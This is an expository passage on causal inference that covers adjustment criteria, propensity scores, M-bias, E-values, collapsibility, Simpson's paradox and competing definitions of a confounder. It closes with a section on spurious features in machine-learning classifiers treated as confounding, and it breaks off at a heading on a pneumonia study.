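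### What the diagram assumes

The strongest assumptions in the diagram are the missing arrows. Leaving out an arrow from pollution to asthma amounts to assuming that pollution causes attacks only through reactivity and antihistamine use. Suppose that schools in polluted areas keep children indoors on bad days, which lowers their exposure to pollution and, separately, to allergens. There is then another open path:

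antihistamine ← pollution ← school policy → asthma

Adjusting for reactivity and sex no longer works, though adjusting for reactivity and pollution still does.

Data can contradict some of these assumptions. The original diagram implies that pollution and asthma are independent among children of the same sex with the same reactivity and antihistamine use. If a large study found otherwise, something in the diagram would be wrong, but the study wouldn't show what. Pollution might trigger attacks directly, or some unrecorded trait might affect both antihistamine use and asthma. (Antihistamine use would then be a collider between the trait and pollution.)

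In the factory example, the data can't even contradict the diagram. It has arrows from smoking to the job, from smoking to disease and from the job to disease, so every pair of variables is connected and any data would fit. The same data would also fit a diagram with the first arrow reversed, in which dusty work drives people to smoke. Smoking would then be a mediator and no adjustment would be needed, so the estimated effect of the job would be the full 8-point difference instead of 2 points.

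Pearl (2009) concludes in *Causal inference in statistics* that statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding. He adds that more data doesn't help. As the sample grows, a statistician's prior guess about an ordinary quantity, such as a risk, matters less, but a causal assumption, such as "the treatment does not change the patient's sex", matters just as much.

### A complete criterion

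Adjusting for a set of variables can give the correct causal effect even when the set fails the back-door criterion. Shpitser and colleagues consider a drug, its outcome and long-term alcohol abuse, where the researcher doesn't know whether the drinking or the drug came first. If the drinking came first, it affects both the response to the drug and the outcome, so the researcher must adjust for it. If the drug came first and led to the drinking, the back-door criterion rules out adjusting for it. But the outcome comes soon after the drug, before alcohol has had time to damage the liver. Among people with the same drug exposure, drinking is therefore unrelated to the outcome, and averaging over it changes nothing. The researcher can adjust for drinking without finding out which came first.

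Their own criterion covers such cases. For a single exposure, it requires the adjustment set to close every non-causal path between exposure and outcome, and to exclude any variable that comes after the exposure on a causal path to the outcome, as well as any effect of such a variable. Shpitser and colleagues proved that this criterion is complete, meaning that if a set fails it, the adjustment formula gives a wrong answer for at least one assignment of probabilities to the diagram.

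Even when no adjustment set works, other formulas can sometimes recover the causal effect. Pearl's front-door formula, for example, applies when a hidden factor affects both exposure and outcome, but the exposure acts only through a measured mediator that the hidden factor doesn't affect directly. The formula combines the effect of the exposure on the mediator with the effect of the mediator on the outcome. Shpitser and colleagues note that most researchers adjust for covariates anyway, because the more general methods require knowing the precise causal relationships, which are very difficult to work out.

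### Ways of making the comparison fair

A researcher can deal with a known confounder before collecting any data. Greenland and colleagues think that perhaps nothing is more effective than restriction, which means studying only people who are alike in the relevant respect. For example, differences in smoking can't confound a study of nonsmokers. But restriction leaves fewer participants, and the results may not apply to anyone else. Matching avoids these problems by choosing a comparison group with, say, the same proportion of smokers as the exposed group. But it's hard to find matches on more than a few factors, and the balance can disappear if more smokers drop out of one group than the other.

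Neither method reliably deals with factors that no one thought of. Randomisation does, subject to the problems with chance and dropout described in the previous section. Researchers can combine it with a form of matching called blocking. In the trial with 16 smokers among 40 people, they could randomise smokers and nonsmokers separately to put exactly 8 smokers in each arm. Other characteristics would still be left to chance.

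If the data already exist, the simplest approach is stratification, as in the comparison of smokers with smokers. It quickly becomes impractical as variables are added. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 strata, so a study of 1,000 workers would average about one person per stratum, often with nobody to compare that person with.

The usual remedy is regression, in which the analyst assumes a mathematical form for the relationship between the outcome, the exposure and the other variables. The analyst can then use data from one stratum to fill gaps in another, but the answer depends on the form being right. Greenland, Pearl and Robins give the example of a standard logistic regression of children's respiratory illness on daily air pollution and sex. The model assumes that pollution multiplies the odds of illness by the same factor in boys and girls, and that the odds rise exponentially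 with pollution. No one knows whether either assumption is true, and tests often have little power to detect serious errors.

A propensity score is a person's probability of being exposed, given the measured covariates. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin showed in 1983 that stratifying on this one number is enough to remove confounding by those covariates. Suppose young smokers and old nonsmokers both have a 50% chance of working in the dusty factory. If we put them in the same stratum, half of each kind will be in each factory, so neither age nor smoking is associated with dust within the stratum, even though the people in it differ in both.

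The analyst can also use the score to weight each person by one over the probability of the exposure they actually had. In the factories, 75% of all smokers and a third of all nonsmokers work in dust. For every 100 workers in the dusty factory, the 60 smokers therefore count as 60/0.75 = 80 people and the 40 nonsmokers as 120. The weighted group has 40% smokers and a risk of 13%, the same risk as the adjustment formula gives. Weights become very large when some people had almost no chance of the exposure they received.

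The main weakness of propensity scores is that the analyst usually has to estimate them with another model, which may be wrong. Greenland and colleagues point out that the sparse data that lead analysts to use the score also make that model hard to test. The score balances only the covariates that went into it, so an unmeasured confounder biases a propensity analysis as it does a regression.

### Adjusting for the wrong thing

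Adjusting for a mediator can hide a real effect. For example, if aspirin saves lives only by reducing platelet clumping, the adjustment formula with clumping as a covariate gives an effect of exactly zero.

Adjusting for a collider can make a harmless exposure appear to have an effect. Suppose that dust is harmless and 10% of workers in both factories have lung disease. A clinic examines everyone from the dusty factory, because the law requires it, but sees workers from the clean factory only if they have lung disease. Among the clinic's patients, 10% of those from the dusty factory have lung disease, compared with 100% of those from the clean factory. A researcher using these records would conclude that dust strongly protects against lung disease.

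Both mistakes involve variables that come after the exposure, so one might hope to avoid harm by adjusting only for things that came before it. Many statisticians have recommended this. Rosenbaum wrote in 2002 that there is "no reason to avoid adjustment for a variable describing subjects before treatment". The counterexample is a diagram with two hidden causes. Hernán and Robins illustrate it with a study of physical activity and cervical cancer:

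physical activity ← health-conscious personality → Pap smear ← precancerous lesion → cervical cancer

If we draw the two hidden causes above the other variables, the arrows form the letter M. Women who care about their health exercise more and see the doctor more often, so they get more Pap smears, which test for precancerous changes. Women with a lesion also get more smears. The path is closed at the smear, so a plain comparison of active and inactive women is unbiased. Among women who had a smear, however, those who don't care much about their health are more likely to have had it because of a lesion. The inactive women in this group therefore have more lesions and later more cancer, which makes exercise appear to protect against cancer.

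Sometimes bias remains whether or not the researcher adjusts for a variable. If having a smear also led women to exercise, an open back-door path would run from exercise through the smear and the lesion to cancer. Adjusting for the smear would close that path but open the M-shaped one. Hernán and Robins say that the solution is to measure another variable, such as one between the lesion and the cancer.

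### How large is the bias from an M?

Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, accept that this bias exists but argue that it is usually too small to matter. They use a linear model in which every variable has a standard deviation of 1 and the exposure has no effect. Let a, b, c and d be the strengths of the four arrows, in order along the path from exposure to outcome. Without adjustment the estimate is 0, which is correct. With adjustment for the variable in the middle it is

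−abcd / (1 − (ab)²)

The numerator is the product of four numbers smaller than one. The bias is −0.0016 if all four are 0.2, −0.0082 if they are 0.3, and −0.15 if they are 0.6.

They also point out that an exact M is easily broken. If the middle variable also affects the exposure and the outcome directly, it is a confounder as well as a collider. With every arrow at 0.2, the bias is then 0.056 without adjustment and −0.0017 with it. When they gave all the arrows the same strength and varied it over its possible range, adjusting gave the smaller bias in about 75% of the range.

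Ding and Miratrix take their main example from an argument between Rubin and Pearl about smoking and lung cancer. Pearl objected to adjusting for whether people wear seat belts. He suggested that seat-belt use reflects a person's attitude to social norms, which also affects smoking, and their attitude to health and safety, which also affects lung cancer. If the two attitudes are independent, the causal diagram is an M. Ding and Miratrix doubt that they are, since income and family background probably shape both. If the correlation between the attitudes and the coefficient on every arrow are all 0.2, adjusting for seat belts reduces the bias by almost 30%. People's attitude to health presumably also affects whether they smoke, which is another reason to adjust.

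In *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, Pearl (2015) agreed with the analysis but not the conclusion. He compared the bias from adjusting in an exact M with the bias from not adjusting when the attitudes are correlated. By his calculation, the first is 21% to 33% of the second when the strengths are 0.2 to 0.3, and 94% to 137% when they are 0.6 to 0.7. He also argued that Ding and Miratrix concentrated on the favourable case, in which the product bcρ is positive and the two biases partly cancel. If the product is negative, they reinforce each other and adjusting increases the bias. Pearl saw no reason to expect positive correlations more often than negative ones, since police are negatively correlated with crime, and prices with quantities bought.

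In their *Reply to Professor Pearl's Comment* (2015), Ding and Miratrix objected that Pearl's ratio compares two scenarios, one with correlated attitudes and one without. For a fixed correlation of 0.2 and the worst combination of signs, they put the extra bias from adjusting at about 17%. They also noted that bcρ is negative only if the two hidden causes tend to occur together but affect the middle variable in opposite directions, and they had found no such case among the published examples they examined. They conceded that adjusting can do real damage in nearly deterministic systems.

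Both sides quote somewhat larger numbers than their formulas give. Pearl's formula gives 20% to 30% for weak arrows and 69% to 92% for strong ones, and the formula in the reply gives 13% rather than 17%. The corrections don't change either argument. The two sides agree about what happens in a given diagram but disagree about which diagrams are common, and they offer little beyond a few examples to settle that question. Thoemmes (2015), in *M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes*, examined a wider range of cases and confirmed some of each side's claims.

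Ding and Miratrix seem to have the better default for medicine and social science, where most arrows are weak and few variables are wholly independent. But a researcher with good reason to believe in an exact M, as in the Pap smear example, should follow the diagram and not adjust for the variable.

### Confounders that no one measured

Adjusting for the best choice of measured variables may still leave confounding by unmeasured ones. Cornfield's group had worked out how strong such a confounder would have to be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Ding and VanderWeele (2015) point out in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* that the original argument covered only a single yes-or-no confounder, assumed that the confounder and the exposure didn't interact, and addressed only whether confounding could explain the whole association.

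They removed all three. Their bound needs two numbers. One, call it r, is the largest factor by which the unmeasured confounder can multiply the risk of the outcome, among either the exposed or the unexposed. The other, s, is the largest factor by which any level of the confounder is more common among the exposed than among the unexposed. Confounding can then inflate the risk ratio by at most

B = r × s / (r + s − 1)

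The smallest true ratio compatible with such a confounder is the observed ratio divided by B. If r is very large, B is close to s, and if s is very large, B is close to r. To explain the whole observed ratio, r and s must therefore each be at least as large as that ratio, which was the older result. The new bound adds that they can't both be close to that minimum.

Suppose no one had recorded smoking in the factories. Smoking multiplies the risk of disease by up to 4 (20% against 5%), and it is 3 times as common in the dusty factory's workforce. Then B = 12/6 = 2, so smoking is just strong enough that it might explain the entire observed ratio of 2. It actually inflates the ratio for the dusty factory's workers by a factor of only 1.75. The inflation would reach the bound of 2 if every worker in the dusty factory smoked and a third of those in the clean one did, instead of 60% and 20%.

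VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, reduced the bound to a single number, the E-value. It is the smallest value that r and s could both have and still explain away the observed risk ratio RR. Setting r = s = x and B = RR gives x² − 2·RR·x + RR = 0, and the larger solution is

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio of 2, this is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. If one of the two associations is weaker than that, the other has to be stronger, as with the associations of 3 and 4 in the factories. For the tenfold risk of lung cancer in smokers, it is about 19.5. Fisher's constitutional factor would therefore need at least one association nearly twice as strong as Cornfield's argument required.

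VanderWeele and Ding apply the measure to a study in which infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as infants fed only breast milk. The study adjusted for income, education and other factors, but not for whether the mothers smoked. If smoking multiplied the risk of death by 4 and was twice as common among mothers who didn't breastfeed, B would be 1.6, and the risk ratio after adjusting for smoking would still be at least 2.4. The E-value is about 7.3. They recommend also calculating it for the end of the confidence interval closer to 1, which here is 1.8 and gives an E-value of 3.0.

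An association can have strong statistical evidence behind it but only weak evidence that it is causal. Breastfeeding is associated with a 20% lower risk of childhood leukaemia. The p-value is below 0.001, meaning chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large, but the E-value is only 1.8. For ovarian cancer in mothers, the p-value is higher, at 0.006, but the association is stronger and the E-value is 3.4.

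The E-value is easy to over-interpret because it depends only on the risk ratio and merely expresses the same result on another scale. An E-value of 2.5 is more reassuring in a study that has already adjusted for income, education, occupation and wealth than in one that recorded only whether people went to college, because the missing confounder would have to act independently of all four. The E-value also doesn't cover selection bias or measurement error. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that methods derived from Cornfield's are best suited to yes-or-no outcomes and risk ratios, and are less convenient for average effects in general.

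Whether an E-value is large depends on which confounders the study left out. *Secondhand smoke exposure and current tobacco and/or nicotine use among adolescents* reports that, after propensity score weighting, teenagers in Kenya and Nigeria who were exposed to other people's smoke were 2.26 times as likely to use tobacco or nicotine themselves. The E-value of 3.95 is less reassuring than it would be if only obscure confounders were missing, because the analysis couldn't include whether the teenagers' friends or parents smoked. Friends who smoke are an obvious source of both the secondhand smoke and the habit, and could plausibly have a fourfold association with each.

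## Rival definitions of confounding and confounders

Adjustment removes confounding only if the researcher's causal assumptions are right, and data alone can't confirm them. Some statisticians have avoided this problem with a different definition, in which a third variable confounds an association if adjusting for that variable changes the association. Smoking fits this definition in the example of the two factories, because adjusting for it changes the difference in lung disease between them.

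A measure of association is collapsible over a variable if it stays the same when the analyst ignores that variable. The statistical view treats confounding as a failure of collapsibility. In *Criteria for confounders in epidemiological studies*, Geng, Guo and Fung (2002) call this approach "collapsibility based" and contrast it with a "comparability based" approach, such as the potential-outcomes definition of Greenland and Robins. Greenland and colleagues found that much of the statistics literature did not distinguish the two ideas.

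The statistical view is appealing because it can be applied with only data on the exposure, the outcome and the third variable. An analyst calculates the association with and without adjusting for the third variable, then compares the results. This requires no potential outcomes or causal diagram, so two analysts who disagree about what causes the outcome will still get the same answer.

### Two examples with odds ratios

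Greenland and colleagues constructed two examples in which the statistical view gives the wrong answer. Both use the odds ratio, a common measure in medical research. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a risk of 60% means odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the untreated group.

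Let Z be a yes-or-no characteristic that affects how people respond. Within each level of Z, if the treated people had gone untreated, they would have responded at the same rate as the untreated people.

| | Response, treated | Response, untreated | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with Z = 1 | 80% | 60% | (0.8/0.2) / (0.6/0.4) = 2.67 |
| People with Z = 0 | 40% | 20% | (0.4/0.6) / (0.2/0.8) = 2.67 |
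| Everyone, balanced groups | 60% | 40% | (0.6/0.4) / (0.4/0.6) = 2.25 |
| Everyone, unbalanced groups | 60% | 36% | (0.6/0.4) / (0.36/0.64) = 2.67 |

In the balanced example, each group has 1,000 people with Z = 1 and 1,000 with Z = 0. Without treatment, 40% of the treated group would have responded, the same as in the untreated group. So there is no confounding, and the treatment multiplied the treated group's odds of responding by 2.25. Yet the odds ratio changes to 2.67 when the analyst adjusts for Z, so the statistical view wrongly implies confounding.

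The unbalanced example adds 500 people with Z = 0 to the untreated group. Only 40% of that group now has Z = 1, and its response rate is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%. The treated group would still have had a rate of 40% without treatment, so the comparison is confounded. The observed odds ratio is 2.67, although the true effect on the treated group is still 2.25. But the odds ratio within each level of Z is also 2.67, so adjusting for Z changes nothing, and the comparison wrongly counts as unconfounded under the statistical view.

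Greenland and colleagues argue that both numbers are correct, but for different questions, so 2.25 is not a diluted version of a real effect of 2.67. The treatment multiplies the odds by 2.67 among people with the same Z and by 2.25 in the group as a whole. An analyst makes a mistake only by using one number to answer the other question. *Making apples from oranges* explains that the two numbers differ even in an ideal randomised trial, however large, if Z helps to predict the outcome.

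### Why risks behave better than odds

In both examples, comparing risk differences correctly shows whether there is confounding. In the balanced example, the difference is 20 percentage points at each level of Z and 20 points overall. In the unbalanced example, it is 20 points at each level and 24 overall, and confounding accounts for the extra 4 points.

This works because a group's risk is an average of the risks in its parts. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2019), in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, write the effect within each level z of Z as a difference in risk and average over the levels:

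Σ [Pr(Y(1) = 1 | Z = z) − Pr(Y(0) = 1 | Z = z)] × Pr(Z = z) = Pr(Y(1) = 1) − Pr(Y(0) = 1)

The overall effect is therefore a weighted average of the effects within each level of Z, even if Z is a confounder. If averaging over Z in this way changes the observed difference, the arithmetic of the measure can't be the reason. Risk ratios have the same property with different weights. In the balanced example, the risk ratio is 1.33 when Z = 1 and 2.00 otherwise. Three quarters of the people who would respond without treatment have Z = 1, so the overall ratio is 0.75 × 1.33 + 0.25 × 2.00, or 1.5.

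No weights can do this for the odds ratio, since any weighted average of 2.67 and 2.67 is 2.67. *Adjustments and their Consequences* (Greenland and Pearl, 2010) explains that this happens because averaging a nonlinear function gives a different result from applying the function to the average. Among the treated, the odds are 4 for people with Z = 1 and 0.67 for the rest. These average 2.33, but the odds for the whole group are 1.5.

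The problem nearly disappears for rare outcomes, because the odds are then almost equal to the risk. It can be small even for fairly common outcomes. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, describes a hypothetical study of 40,000 people in which 22.5% get the disease and sex is perfectly balanced. Adjusting for sex changes the odds ratio only from 2.43 to 2.50.

Pearce's main concern is case-control studies, in which researchers compare people who have a disease with a sample of controls. He shows that whether the odds ratio from such a study estimates a collapsible measure depends on how the researchers choose the controls. If they sample from everyone who was in the population at the start, it estimates the population's risk ratio, which is collapsible. If they sample only from people who are still healthy at the end, it estimates the population's odds ratio, which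 is not collapsible. Colleagues of his had assumed that noncollapsibility must be a problem in case-control studies because these often have about as many cases as controls.

Even with risk differences, the statistical view is reliable only if the third variable is sufficient to control confounding. Geng and colleagues imagine 300 exposed and 300 unexposed people aged 20 to 59, and an exposure that has no effect. The disease affects 52% of the exposed and 58% of the unexposed, so the whole difference is confounding. Adjusting for age in ten-year groups leaves the unexposed figure at 58%, which suggests that age is irrelevant. Adjusting in twenty-year groups brings it to 52%, the correct value. The ten-year groups fail because the exposed and unexposed people within them still differ in risk. Geng and colleagues warn against merging age groups in the hope of correcting confounding, because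 no one could tell from real data which grouping works.

### Simpson's paradox

Simpson's paradox is a more dramatic failure of collapsibility. An association appears, disappears or reverses when the analyst divides a population into parts. The name comes from a 1951 paper by the statistician Edward Simpson, although Pearson and Yule had described similar cases half a century earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) reproduces Simpson's numbers:

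| | Recovered, treated | Recovered, untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 13 (62%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Women | 12 of 27 (44%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

The treatment seems to help both men and women, but not patients in general. Men recover more often and were less likely to get the treatment, which hides its benefit in the bottom row. Early Covid-19 data showed a complete reversal. A larger share of known cases died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China. This is possible only if Italy's cases were more concentrated in the age groups with higher death rates.

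Dividing the data seems to give the better answer in both examples, but the opposite choice can be right for the very same numbers. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, credits Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick with showing this in 1981. They used an example about plants, for which Pearl substitutes blood pressure. Suppose the top row of Simpson's table contains patients with low blood pressure after treatment, instead of men, and the second row contains patients with high blood pressure. If doctors assigned the treatment at random, and we ignore chance, then the drug raises blood pressure, because only 13 of the 40 treated patients have low blood pressure, compared with 7 of the 12 untreated ones. This harm cancels whatever good the drug does in other ways, so the bottom row is now correct and the drug is useless overall.

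The association changes by the same amount in both versions, but only the version with men and women involves confounding. This is a more serious problem for the statistical view than the odds ratio examples, because switching to a different measure doesn't solve it. The analyst has to know whether the treatment affects the third variable.

The statistical view also does not tell the analyst when to stop adding variables. In one of Pearl's hypothetical examples, students who smoke get higher grades overall than students who don't, but lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again within every combination of age and parental income.

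Pearl argues that the paradox surprises people because they read associations as effects. An action that makes an event more likely in every part of a population must also make it more likely in the whole population, provided that the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the parts. A drug doesn't change anyone's sex, so if it helps both men and women, it must help patients overall. People mistakenly read the bottom row of Simpson's table as a measure of the drug's effect.

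Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, object that confounding can't explain some cases of the paradox. Whether they are right depends partly on how broadly one defines the paradox. The broadest definition covers any case in which the overall association is stronger or weaker than the association in every part. The balanced example has no confounding but fits this definition, because its overall odds ratio of 2.25 is below the 2.67 in both parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treating the same proportion of people in every part rules out such cases for risk differences and risk ratios but not for odds ratios. It does rule out reversals for all three measures, so Pearl's explanation works better for reversals, which people find most surprising.

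### The 10% rule

Epidemiologists often apply the statistical view as a rule of thumb. They estimate the effect with and without a covariate, and discard the covariate if the estimate changes by less than 10%. Pearce calls this approach common and very convenient.

The rule leads to both mistakes described above when applied to odds ratios. In the balanced example, the estimate rises by about 19%, so the analyst keeps Z although there is no confounding. In the unbalanced example, the estimate doesn't change, so the analyst discards Z although the comparison is confounded. Pearce is less worried about the second mistake, because the estimate is the same with or without the covariate. That is true if the analyst adjusts by averaging the odds ratios from each level of Z. But the analyst could also apply the untreated risks of 60% and 20% to the treated group, which is split evenly between the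 two levels of Z. This gives an expected risk without treatment of 40%, and from that the correct odds ratio of 2.25.

Using risks avoids these mistakes, but not the mistake of adjusting for the wrong variable. In the blood pressure version of Simpson's table, adjusting for blood pressure moves the estimated benefit from zero to about 4 percentage points, so an analyst who follows the rule would keep the adjustment and report the wrong answer.

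The 10% figure also has little justification. Lee (2014), in *Is a Cutoff of 10% Appropriate for the Change-in-Estimate Criterion*, wrote that no one had ever evaluated it. In his simulations, the cutoffs that gave a 5% significance level or 80% power varied with sample size, effect strength and other factors.

*Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains that analysts can legitimately use the rule to shorten a list of covariates, but only if the list is already sufficient to control confounding. They need causal knowledge to choose that initial list, so the rule can't replace causal knowledge.

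### Six definitions of a confounder

Defining confounding as a difference between groups, rather than a change in an association, makes it less clear what a confounder is. Greenland and colleagues describe confounders as the covariates "responsible" for the difference, but several covariates may be jointly responsible. *On the Definition of a Confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) compares six candidate definitions from the literature, all limited to variables that come before the exposure.

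Two of the definitions use minimally sufficient adjustment sets, which are sufficient sets that contain no smaller sufficient set. In the earlier diagram of antihistamines and asthma, airway reactivity and sex form one such set, and airway reactivity and air pollution form another.

VanderWeele and Shpitser argue that researchers take for granted that adjusting for all the confounders should remove the confounding, and that each confounder should be useful in some context. The second condition means that, for some possibly empty set of other covariates, adjusting for the confounder as well eliminates or reduces bias. The table gives each definition a short name and shows how it fares on both conditions.

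| Name | A variable is a confounder if | Does adjusting for all of them remove confounding? | Is each one useful in some context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | it is associated with the exposure, and with the outcome given the exposure, perhaps within levels of other covariates | Yes, barring exact cancellations | No |
| Path-blocking | it blocks a back-door path | Yes | No |
| Always needed | it belongs to every minimally sufficient set | No | Yes |
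| Sometimes needed | it belongs to at least one minimally sufficient set | Yes | Yes |
| Bias-reducing | adjusting for it brings the estimate closer to the truth in some context | No | It reduces bias but may never eliminate it |
| Estimate-changing | adjusting for it changes the estimate in some context | No | No |

The traditional definition fails because of the M-shaped diagram, as in the study of exercise and cervical cancer:

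exercise ← personality → Pap smear ← lesion → cancer

The smear is associated with both exercise and cancer, so it is a confounder under the traditional definition, but adjusting for it never helps. Adjusting for it alone biases an otherwise correct estimate, and once the analyst has adjusted for personality or lesions, adding the smear makes no difference. The estimate-changing definition also wrongly counts the smear as a confounder, because adjusting for it changes the estimate.

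The path-blocking definition includes variables that block one path but leave another open. Suppose the clean factory is reluctant to hire people who carry lighters, and is also reluctant to hire smokers whether or not they carry one. Lighters then block this back-door path:

job ← lighter ← smoking → lung disease

But smoking also affects the job directly, and adjusting for lighters leaves that path open. Once the analyst adjusts for smoking, adjusting for lighters too removes no further bias. Adjusting for lighters alone may even make the estimate worse. VanderWeele and Shpitser give a numerical example with the same arrows in which the true effect is 25 percentage points. The unadjusted estimate is 26.7 points, and adjusting for the variable in the lighter's position raises it to 26.9.

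The always-needed definition excludes too many variables. In the asthma diagram, only airway reactivity belongs to both minimally sufficient sets, and adjusting for it alone doesn't remove the confounding. In other cases, the definition may identify no confounders at all. Suppose smoking damages the lungs only through tar, and researchers measure the tar in people's lungs before they start work. Adjusting for either smoking or tar is then enough, so neither is always needed and neither counts as a confounder, even though confounding is present. Smoking would count as one if the researchers had left tar out of the diagram, but a variable's status shouldn't depend on how much detail someone chooses to draw.

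The bias-reducing definition can exclude a variable that causes confounding if the errors cancel. In another example from VanderWeele and Shpitser, 30% of people would get the outcome if everyone were exposed and 20% if no one were, but confounding makes the observed risks 40% and 30%. The true and observed differences are both 10 percentage points, so adjusting for the variable that causes the confounding does not reduce the bias in the difference. Under this definition, that variable is therefore not a confounder for the difference, although both observed risks are wrong. It is a confounder for the ratio, because the true ratio is 1.5 and the observed one is 1.33.

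### Why "sometimes needed" passes

VanderWeele and Shpitser recommend the sometimes-needed definition, which counts a variable as a confounder if it belongs to at least one minimally sufficient adjustment set. Any such variable is useful in at least one context, because adjusting for the rest of that set removes the confounding only when the variable is included.

Adjusting for all such variables removes confounding, though this is less obvious because adding a collider to an adjustment set can open a path. In the asthma diagram, pollution, sex and reactivity are each sometimes needed, and adjusting for all three removes confounding. VanderWeele and Shpitser proved that the same is true in every causal diagram. They first show that any member of a minimally sufficient set is a direct or indirect cause of the exposure or the outcome. They then show that some of the exposure's direct causes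 form a minimally sufficient set. Finally, they prove that adding other causes of the exposure or the outcome to that set never reopens a back-door path, as long as the exposure doesn't affect the added variables.

In the M-shaped diagram the smallest sufficient set is empty, so there are no confounders under this definition. This seems right, because the diagram has no confounding.

Some variables can reduce bias but never eliminate it. VanderWeele and Shpitser call a variable a surrogate confounder if it meets the bias-reducing definition but not the sometimes-needed one. Lighters are an example if employers ignore them and no one recorded who smokes. Suppose 90% of smokers and 10% of nonsmokers in both factories carry one. Comparing the factories separately among carriers and noncarriers, then averaging over the combined workforce, reduces the difference in lung disease from 8 points to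 about 4.5, still above the true effect of 2 points. The improvement comes entirely from the link between lighters and smoking, so adjusting for lighters doesn't help once the analysis includes smoking. *Principles of confounder selection* notes that adjusting for a proxy usually reduces bias but isn't guaranteed to.

VanderWeele and Shpitser acknowledge that another definition also passes both tests on causal diagrams. It defines a confounder as a variable that turns some insufficient set of covariates into a sufficient one. They reject it because it would make personality a confounder in the M-shaped diagram, where adjusting for personality only removes the bias created by adjusting for the smear. An analyst who doesn't adjust for the smear has no such bias to remove. VanderWeele and Shpitser's choice of the sometimes-needed definition therefore rests partly on a judgement about how people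 use the word, and not on the two tests alone.

That case also suggests that researchers who call something a confounder should say what else is in the analysis. If a study recruits only women who have had a smear, personality and lesions become confounders in that study. VanderWeele and Shpitser offer a conditional version of their definition for such cases, similar to what James Robins and Hal Morgenstern proposed in 1987. The conditional version would also prevent some pointless adjustments. Suppose adjusting for height and weight together is enough to control confounding, and so is adjusting for body mass index alone. All three are confounders, but an analyst who has adjusted for height and weight gains nothing by adding body mass index.

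An analyst cannot establish from data alone that a variable meets the recommended definition, because that requires knowing which sets are sufficient. Data can confirm that a variable meets the traditional or estimate-changing definition, but the Pap smear meets both.

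## The view that spurious features come from confounding

Many machine learning researchers explain spurious features the way epidemiologists explain the association between carrying a lighter and lung cancer. A third factor affects both the label and an irrelevant part of the input, so the two are associated although neither causes the other. A model trained on such data learns the association, which biases its predictions. If this account is right, the two fields have the same problem, and machine learning researchers could use epidemiology's definitions and methods.

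### A hidden common cause

Lalletti and Teso (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Concept Drift*, write that spurious correlations appear when "unobserved confounders correlate the desired outcome and unrelated (non-causal) input variables". One of their examples is a classifier that has to distinguish wolves from huskies. The place where someone takes a photograph affects both the background and the kind of animal in it:

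snow in the picture ← location → wolf or husky

Wolves appear on snow more often than huskies do, so the classifier learns to look for snow.

In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) use confounding to explain spurious associations in both medicine and images. In their medical example, a doctor gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients, which makes the expensive treatments look worse. In ImageNet photographs, a bird's surroundings are an unrecorded variable that puts trees and boughs in the picture, and classifiers come to rely on them. Kaddour and colleagues call this reliance "a feature, not a bug", because ignoring a useful association would be wasteful unless the developers had forbidden its use.

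A common cause explains why the association between wolves and snow exists and why it can disappear. Wolves in a zoo may stand on concrete, so a classifier that relies on snow will miss them. The association is systematic, as the confounding in the factories was, so more photographs from the same places would not weaken it. Recognizing that snow is the wrong feature to use requires knowing how the photographs came to be taken, because the photographs alone don't show it.

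Formal versions of the view may not fit its examples. Lalletti and Teso write the distribution of the training data as p(X, Y | C = c), the distribution at a single value of the confounder C. But a common cause produces an association when data from different values of it are mixed. Snow and wolves, for example, are associated across photographs from many places, but not among photographs from one place. The formula makes more sense if C stands for how someone collected the dataset rather than for the location of each picture.

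### Two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals each scan 1,000 patients. A disease affects 40% of the patients at the first hospital and 10% at the second. Technicians leave a small marker on 90% of scans at the first hospital and 10% at the second, regardless of which patients are ill.

| | Diseased, with marker | Diseased, without marker |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 360 of 900 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
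| Second hospital | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Both | 370 of 1,000 (37%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) |

Within each hospital, the disease is equally common among patients with and without a marked scan, but in the pooled data it is nearly three times as common among those with one. Let A be the patients with marked scans and B the rest. The marker does not affect the disease, so A's risk would have been 37% without the marker (A₀), the same as with it (A₁). B's risk without the marker (B₀) is 13%. Under Greenland and Robins's definition, the whole 24-point difference is therefore due to confounding. Adjusting for the hospital gives a risk of 25% with or without the marker.

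A developer trains a model on the pooled scans and sells it to a third hospital, where 10% of patients have the disease and technicians mark every scan. If the model uses only the marker, it assigns everyone there a risk of 37%. A model that ignored the marker would predict 25% for everyone, which is also too high but closer. Using the marker lowers the average squared error at the training hospitals from 0.188 to 0.173 but raises it at the new hospital from 0.113 to 0.163.

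A real classifier would also look at the patient's lungs. Suppose a shadow appears on the scans of 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, at every hospital and with or without a marker. A shadow then multiplies the odds of disease by 4. For a marked scan with a shadow, the model predicts a 70% probability of disease, but the correct figure at the new hospital is 31%. If doctors there treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 50%, they will treat 260 people out of 1,000, of whom 180 are healthy.

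The model still ranks these patients correctly, though. Every scan at the new hospital has the marker, so the marker raises every score, and patients with a shadow still score higher than patients without one. A hospital that only needed to decide which scans to read first could still rely on the model. The harm a spurious feature does depends on what people use the predictions for and how the feature varies where they use them.

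### The pneumonia study

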